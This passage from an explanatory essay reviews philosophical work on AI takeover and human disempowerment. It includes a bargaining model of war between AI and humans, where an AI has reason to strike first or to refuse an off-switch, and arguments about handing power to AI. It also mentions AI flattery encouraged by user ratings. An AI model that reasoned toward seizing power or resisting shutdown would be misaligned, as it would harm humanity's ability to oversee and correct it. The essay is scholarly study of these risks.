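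Some ordinary users also hand over some of their decisions to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The most common severe problem was the potential to badly distort someone's beliefs about reality, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them, and appeared to send what they got. Some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

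Sharma and colleagues call this *situational disempowerment*, but it isn't quite any of the losses Bales describes. It happens to a user in a particular situation, and the user may keep all their earlier capacities. Someone who asks AI to write a message to their partner can still write their own, and the assistant doesn't gain money or authority when they send it. The study is better evidence about how readily people defer to AI. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately or severely risky, so companies that train AI to please users might encourage more such conversations.

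### The Goldilocks zone

Bales points out that more powerful AI isn't always more likely to control humans, though the claims about capability and numbers can give that impression. A weak system can't control people, and a system that does everything better than they do, and that they can't hope to stop, has no reason to. For AI systems to disempower humans by gaining power over them, their capabilities probably have to fall between these extremes.

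If AI progresses fairly continuously, it should pass through this zone at some point. Today's systems are much weaker than humanity as a whole, so they would have to become strong enough to control people before they became so strong that people were irrelevant. But even if progress is continuous, the zone may not exist. By the time a system can overpower humans, it may already be able to do all their work and have nothing to fear from them.

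The zone might be wider if AI capabilities are uneven. Bales notes that a system could be good enough at some things to seize power while still needing human help with others. The gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on matters of judgement is a mild reason to take this possibility seriously, although the gap may close. If there are many systems with different levels of capability, some would probably fall in the zone, but stronger systems might decide what happens to humans, and those in the zone might prefer AI labour to human labour.

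Disempowerment of this kind might also be temporary. A system could control humans while it needed them and leave them alone once it didn't, especially if its goals were narrow. If its goals were broad, it might still take humans' land and energy, since the argument from resources doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone.

### Would AI systems use force?

A system in the zone would benefit from human labour, or at least from humans not interfering. It might get these by trading with humans. Bales compares this to relations between countries, where war can bring heavy losses even for the winner, and trade is often a less damaging way to benefit from other people's work. Trade may also make war less likely, since fighting would disrupt it.

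Force would be risky for an AI system as well. Humans would probably retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and they could use whatever AI systems they still controlled. These might be less advanced than the attacker, but they would reduce its advantage. If several powerful AI systems were competing, humans could also ally with some of them against the attacker.

These reasons for peace partly conflict. Bales cites research by Martin and colleagues suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. Trade might therefore do the most to prevent conflict in a world with just one advanced AI system, but humans would then have no other advanced system to ally with.

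Peaceful dealings could still disempower people. Bales mentions critics who say that rich countries use trade institutions to control poorer ones, and AI systems might likewise use economic pressure and manipulation. But we would need a further argument to show that humans would lose power, and how much.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein tests the hope for peace with a model from the study of war. As Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, sets it up, two sides are bargaining over a pot of resources. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. Let the pot be worth 1, let p be the AI side's chance of winning, and let d be the proportion that war destroys. Then the two sides can expect from war:

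AI: p(1 − d)

Humans: (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot by fighting. Any split that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both than war. If they agree about each side's chance of winning, there is always a split that both prefer to war, because war destroys something they could have shared.

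They might not agree. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, while humans still think the odds are even. The AI side won't accept less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and humans won't accept less than 0.4. That adds up to 1.04, which is more than there is. In general, no split will satisfy both if the AI side's estimate of its own chance exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than

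d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, a deal remains possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning differ by no more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy only 5 per cent, a disagreement of about 5 points is enough to prevent a deal. If it would destroy half, no disagreement could rule one out. Bales is therefore right to stress the damage war would do, but how much that damage favours peace depends on how well each side can judge the other's strength.

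Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge their chances of winning a war. There have been no previous wars between them, and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Both sides may bluff. Many people may also assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool, and so take human victory for granted. The dispute over METR's measurements makes such misjudgment more believable. Estimates of how long a software task AI can handle can differ by a factor of 33, so people would probably disagree about how a war would go too.

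### Why a bargain might not last

Two sides can agree about everything and still fail to make peace because one of them is getting stronger. Goldstein calls this a power shift. For example, suppose that AI has an even chance of winning a war today but will have a 90 per cent chance in a few years, and that both sides know it. War would destroy 20 per cent in either case. Suppose also that everything there is to share is worth 1 before the shift and 9 after it.

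If humans fight now, they have an even chance of getting 80 per cent of the whole 10, so they expect 4. If they make peace, the AI side will later be able to expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the remaining 9 by fighting. It won't settle for less, which leaves humans with at most 0.28 × 9 = 2.52. Even if humans also get the whole 1 available before the shift, their total is 3.52, less than the 4 they expect from fighting now. Both sides would prefer a permanent equal split, which gives each 5, to war. But the AI side can't credibly promise to keep to that split once it is stronger. Humans therefore have a reason to attack early, and the AI side, seeing this, has a reason to attack first.

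Some of the things the two sides might bargain over would shift power between them. An AI system would be weaker in every later negotiation if it agreed to an off-switch, and stronger if humans let it improve itself. Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies can limit a war by sparing each other's cities, but an AI side may have no cities for humans to spare in return.

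*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster research does not necessarily mean a better chance of winning a war, but it would tend to make a power shift faster, and Goldstein notes that fast shifts leave less time to find a settlement.

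Sudden jumps in power are worse than steady growth, because rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if the change is gradual. This complicates the Goldilocks zone argument, since continuous progress makes AI more likely to pass through the zone but also makes a peaceful bargain easier to maintain while it does.

Goldstein limits the model to roughly human-level AI for much the same reason that Bales needs the zone. A far stronger AI would not have to weigh the losses from war, any more than a person does when stepping on an anthill. A peaceful bargain also becomes worth less to humans as AI becomes stronger. If the AI side has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, humans can expect 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent of the resources, from fighting. They would therefore be better off accepting 1 per cent, which would mean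 losing nearly all their resources without anyone using force.

### Bales's verdict

Bales compares these claims with the views of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to draw attention to AI takeover. Both imagine AI systems that are radically more capable than humans, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit. Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if they're right. But he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and the case for radical disempowerment notably weaker without them. He concludes that the matter is unsettled.

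In the notes, Bales is more sceptical. In one, he gives two reasons to doubt that AI will seek power insatiably: parts of the argument for expecting this are questionable, and people will probably act to reduce the risk. In another, he says that without strong evidence we should be sceptical of extreme views about AI progress and of apocalyptic claims, so we have reason to doubt that a takeover will happen if the arguments for it are speculative. He doesn't defend this principle in the paper, which dates from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 measurements should make us less sceptical about fast AI progress, but they give us much less reason to change our minds about whether AI will seek power insatiably.

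## Would human disempowerment be bad?

Bales mostly sets this question aside, but makes a few remarks on it in the paper's notes. In one, he distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of society from people losing democratic control. An AI takeover would disenfranchise humanity in either case, but nearly everyone under the dictator already had no say, so they might have little to regret.

Another remark concerns AI systems with *moral status*, which means that they matter morally for their own sake. Suppose a society contained one billion humans and nine billion such systems, each with one vote. Humans would have a tenth of the votes, and Bales allows that this sort of arrangement might be just. It wouldn't follow that creating the nine billion had been a good idea. (Parents owe a great deal to a child once it exists, but that doesn't show that they ought to have had it.)

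Bales applies the same distinction to the galaxy case, in which humans keep the Earth and AI systems take the rest. He adds that how bad this would be also depends on whether the AI civilisation is itself morally desirable and whether morality is insatiable, in the sense of requiring us to devote vast resources to doing good whenever we can. Losing the galaxy matters little if it's enough for people on Earth to live well, but if we ought to fill the galaxy with happy lives, losing it means losing nearly all the possible value, unless the AI systems fill it with happy lives themselves.

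Two of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment include a value judgement in their definitions. Domination is *illegitimate* power over people, and incapacitation takes away their ability to build *flourishing* lives. Disenfranchisement is defined only by who has influence, which may be why people disagree most about whether it would be bad.

There is least dispute about whether incapacitation would be bad. People who can't get food or keep up friendships are badly off on almost any view of what makes a life go well. Even Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, defends some kinds of human disempowerment partly because he thinks they needn't make individual humans worse off. In a 2024 comment on Dung's paper, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" was too vague because it failed to pick out, for example, a world in which humans get less than 1 per cent of all income but have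 a high standard of living. Bales's terms mostly deal with this complaint, since those humans might be disenfranchised but wouldn't be incapacitated.

### Domination by a friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we shouldn't want even the lucky outcome. Sparrow relies on Pettit's view that you are unfree if someone is able to interfere arbitrarily in your choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of your interests and opinions. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, roughly like this:

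1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should want nothing to have the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A superintelligence would have that power even if it were friendly.
4. So we should hope that there is never a superintelligence, friendly or not.

Sparrow spends most of the paper defending the third step. An AI that interfered only when this was good for us would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Sparrow also thinks it wouldn't be enough for an AI to ask people what they wanted and then do it. A government has to listen to its citizens, but they also need some way to stop it when it fails to convince them, and in the last resort they can overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow it.

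Even if developers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us, it could still harm us if it wanted to. Sparrow says that our freedom would be safe only if the AI *couldn't* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Even if someone did, the machine's fixed idea of our interests might be wrong.

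Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Even if a superintelligence never used its power, humans would fail this test with it and might spend their time trying to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us.

Luck compares building a superintelligence to taking a flight. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. If Sparrow is right, even the best outcome of building a superintelligence is something like the hijacking.

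Luck objects that Sparrow's argument also implies that we shouldn't want God to exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is also perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in our choices whenever it liked, we couldn't overthrow it, and we wouldn't be its equals. Luck expects many people to find the conclusion hard to accept. But one could accept it, since someone who cares enough about freedom might be sorry to learn that God exists.

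For those who won't, Luck suggests giving up the first step. In Luck's example, AI technology makes humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxuries. Humanity then destroys or dominates all other sentient life, unless the AI can act against human interests and steps in to prevent this. The future in which the AI steps in is better, even though it dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while still allowing something to overrule us for the right reasons. As a more ordinary example, Luck cites Anca Gheaus's argument that children can't have the care and intimacy they need unless their parents have some power to dominate them.

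These examples show that a loss of freedom can be worth accepting, but they don't show that it isn't a loss. Luck agrees that we have to weigh it against the good the interference does, and Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how valuable freedom is.

Luck's reply also depends heavily on the AI being good. Swinburne's God is necessarily good, but an AI system will be good only if its developers succeed, and if they fail there may be no way to remove it. Parental power is much safer, because it ends when the child grows up, and until then a court can take the child away from a bad parent. Luck isn't particularly confident that even a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to overrule us. Bales assumes that AI systems won't care about human flourishing at all, and under that assumption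 the reply doesn't apply. At most, Luck has shown that we need to know how likely a bad outcome is before we refuse to take the risk.

### Would disenfranchisement be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly all humans without anyone intending it. He argues fairly briefly that the rest of the future would depend on whatever goals the systems happened to have, and there's no guarantee that pursuing those goals would produce anything of value. Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence would bring better goals. He points out that if you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to try to win. AI systems might also behave well because cooperation benefits them, but he thinks it would be unwise to depend on this once they were much more powerful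 than us.

Carlsmith doesn't think humans have some deep right to power over the AI systems they build, and he says sharing power with them may ultimately be the right path. But he wants people to choose that path deliberately, understanding what they are choosing, and a takeover would deprive them of the choice. His premise is therefore compatible with the view that a world run mostly by AI could be good.

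Barnett goes further, and suggests it could be good for humans to lose most of their relative power gradually and peacefully. In a 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compares humans to the aristocrats who lost influence because of the industrial revolution. Few people think this was bad. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise trade with AI systems that had quite different goals, and both might benefit. The AI systems might also matter morally, in which case their gains would count too. Barnett thinks it is much more plausible to draw a moral line between sentient and non-sentient minds than between biological and silicon ones.

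### What protected the aristocrats?

Ian Turner, another commenter, asked Barnett what humans would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retired people do. He said the law would protect this property, and that any individual today is extremely weak compared with everyone else combined, but most people don't live in fear of everyone else robbing them.

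Turner wasn't persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He also pointed out that AI systems would probably manage capital better than humans, and might eventually own all of it. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose humans own 90 units of capital and AI systems own 10. Human capital grows by 5 per cent a year, AI capital grows by 10 per cent, and nobody spends anything. Then after *t* years the human share is

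90 × 1.05ᵗ / (90 × 1.05ᵗ + 10 × 1.10ᵗ)

The human share of wealth falls to half after about 47 years and to about 8 per cent after a century, but by then humans own more than 130 times as much as they did at the start. Barnett could say this is the kind of disempowerment he has in mind. Whether humans would be comfortable depends on what they need to buy. If AI systems want the same land and energy and can outbid them, being 130 times richer may not help much.

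*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, contains a possible solution: humans could have superhuman AI invest for them, and tax any wages that AI systems earned. Humans would then get much the same returns as anyone else. But this requires AI that doesn't sabotage its clients, and a government that can still collect the tax. The notes also include the caveat that only a small fraction of people would own most of the capital. Nearly all aristocrats had some property to live off, but many people today have none.

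History doesn't clearly support Barnett either. David Duvenaud, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and others, uses the English aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that people living off the work of AI would be a kind of aristocracy, and that real aristocracies faded within one or two hundred years of industrialisation, in some countries violently. Barnett can accept that aristocrats lost their power, because his argument requires only that such a loss can be tolerable, as it often was where it happened peacefully.

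The aristocracy's loss of power to industrialists was tolerable partly because aristocrats could become industrialists or marry into their families. The two groups also needed much the same things, so a society that suited factory owners suited dukes as well. And because factory owners wanted their own property to be secure, they had a reason to uphold laws that also protected the dukes. AI systems might have a similar reason to respect human property if their own rights depended on the same laws. But people have often protected property among themselves while taking land from outsiders, and AI systems could do the same to us. They also don't need food or breathable air, so a world that suited them might not suit us. If, as Bales assumes, they don't care about human flourishing, we would be relying almost entirely on the law remaining useful to them.

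The analogy also may not hold for those who gain power. The decline of the aristocracy was good largely because millions of other people gained from it, and nobody doubts that those people could be happy or miserable. If AI systems can't be, there may be nobody whose gains make up for what humans lose.

### Handing over power on purpose

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* briefly argues that it might be better to hand decisions to AI deliberately, provided the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably has the goals we want it to have. Humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. Insisting that humans decide might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Handing over decisions could even increase our effective control, since more of what we wanted would happen. If so, it isn't obvious that Bales should count this as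 disenfranchisement, because the AI systems would be carrying out human aims.

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants to give AI more independence than that. The proposal is to hand most high-stakes decisions to systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. The handoff would come only after we had strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming against us and had tested them on lesser decisions, such as running a company. In a compromise version, humans would get the solar system and AI systems would decide what happens everywhere else. This is nearly Bales's galaxy case, except that humans would have agreed to it.

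Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that almost all future sentient beings will probably be digital, and that keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise them. Democracy may also be valuable for the quality of its decisions. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop, and we already leave most political decisions to elected representatives.

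The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can remove their representatives. Sparrow would say that this difference is decisive. Bales's distinction between deciding beforehand and judging afterwards is also relevant. If billions of digital people existed, it might well be unjust to deny them a say, but we could avoid the injustice by not creating them. Bentham's Bulldog would presumably reply that we'd then lose all their happy lives, which raises again the question of whether morality is insatiable. But Bentham's Bulldog agrees that it would be extremely bad to give control of the world to AI systems with the wrong values, the kind Bales's paper is about.

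### AI systems that want to serve

Another way to keep humans in power would be to build AI systems that want nothing except to serve us. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that we would have reason not to build such systems if they had moral status. The servants Bales imagines are about as sophisticated as humans. They enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time, though they never want to.

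Bales thinks that creating AI servants would still impair their autonomy, which is roughly their ability to govern themselves, partly because all their desires would depend on someone else's. A servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and wants to drive because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares this to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to serving her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants. He sees a lack of self-respect in both cases. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, had already objected to AI that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators. Bales thinks the dependence of a servant's desires is a problem even if the servant never sacrifices anything.

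It also matters how the servants came to have these desires. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, an easy-going student, so that she becomes psychologically just like the industrious Ann. Yet it's natural to think that only Ann is autonomous. Outside influences shape everyone's desires, so Bales has to explain why an ordinary upbringing is different from hypnosis. He answers that an influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency, as it does when a creator designs a person to be a tool.

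One might object that the servants would not otherwise have existed, and that a happy life of service is no worse for them than no life at all. Whether this excuses their creators depends on whether an act can be wrong when it leaves nobody worse off. Philosophers dispute this in many cases unrelated to AI.

If Bales is right, making AI systems that want only to serve us is morally problematic, though it's one of the more comfortable ways of staying in charge. Carlsmith suggests that making AI systems want to behave as we wish would help make our treatment of them acceptable, since we wouldn't have to force them. Bales's argument implies that this isn't enough if serving us is all they want. Protecting human freedom could also conflict with AI autonomy. Sparrow thinks that we'd be free only if a superintelligence were incapable of wanting to act against us, but giving it unchangeable desires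 for our benefit could impair its autonomy.

But the conflict is limited. It doesn't arise for AI systems without moral status. Bales's reasons against creating willing servants could also be outweighed, perhaps by the need to prevent a takeover. The paper leaves open how we should treat such servants once they exist. It also concerns only systems that want nothing but to serve, and Bales suggests that an AI could serve humans to some extent, alongside projects of its own, without losing its autonomy. A system that could never want to attack people, but otherwise lived as it liked, wouldn't be a servant. Bales doesn't conclude that humans should give up power to AI. But if AI systems with moral status had their own lives and projects, they might reasonably ask for some say in how society is run, and humans would have to decide how much to give them.
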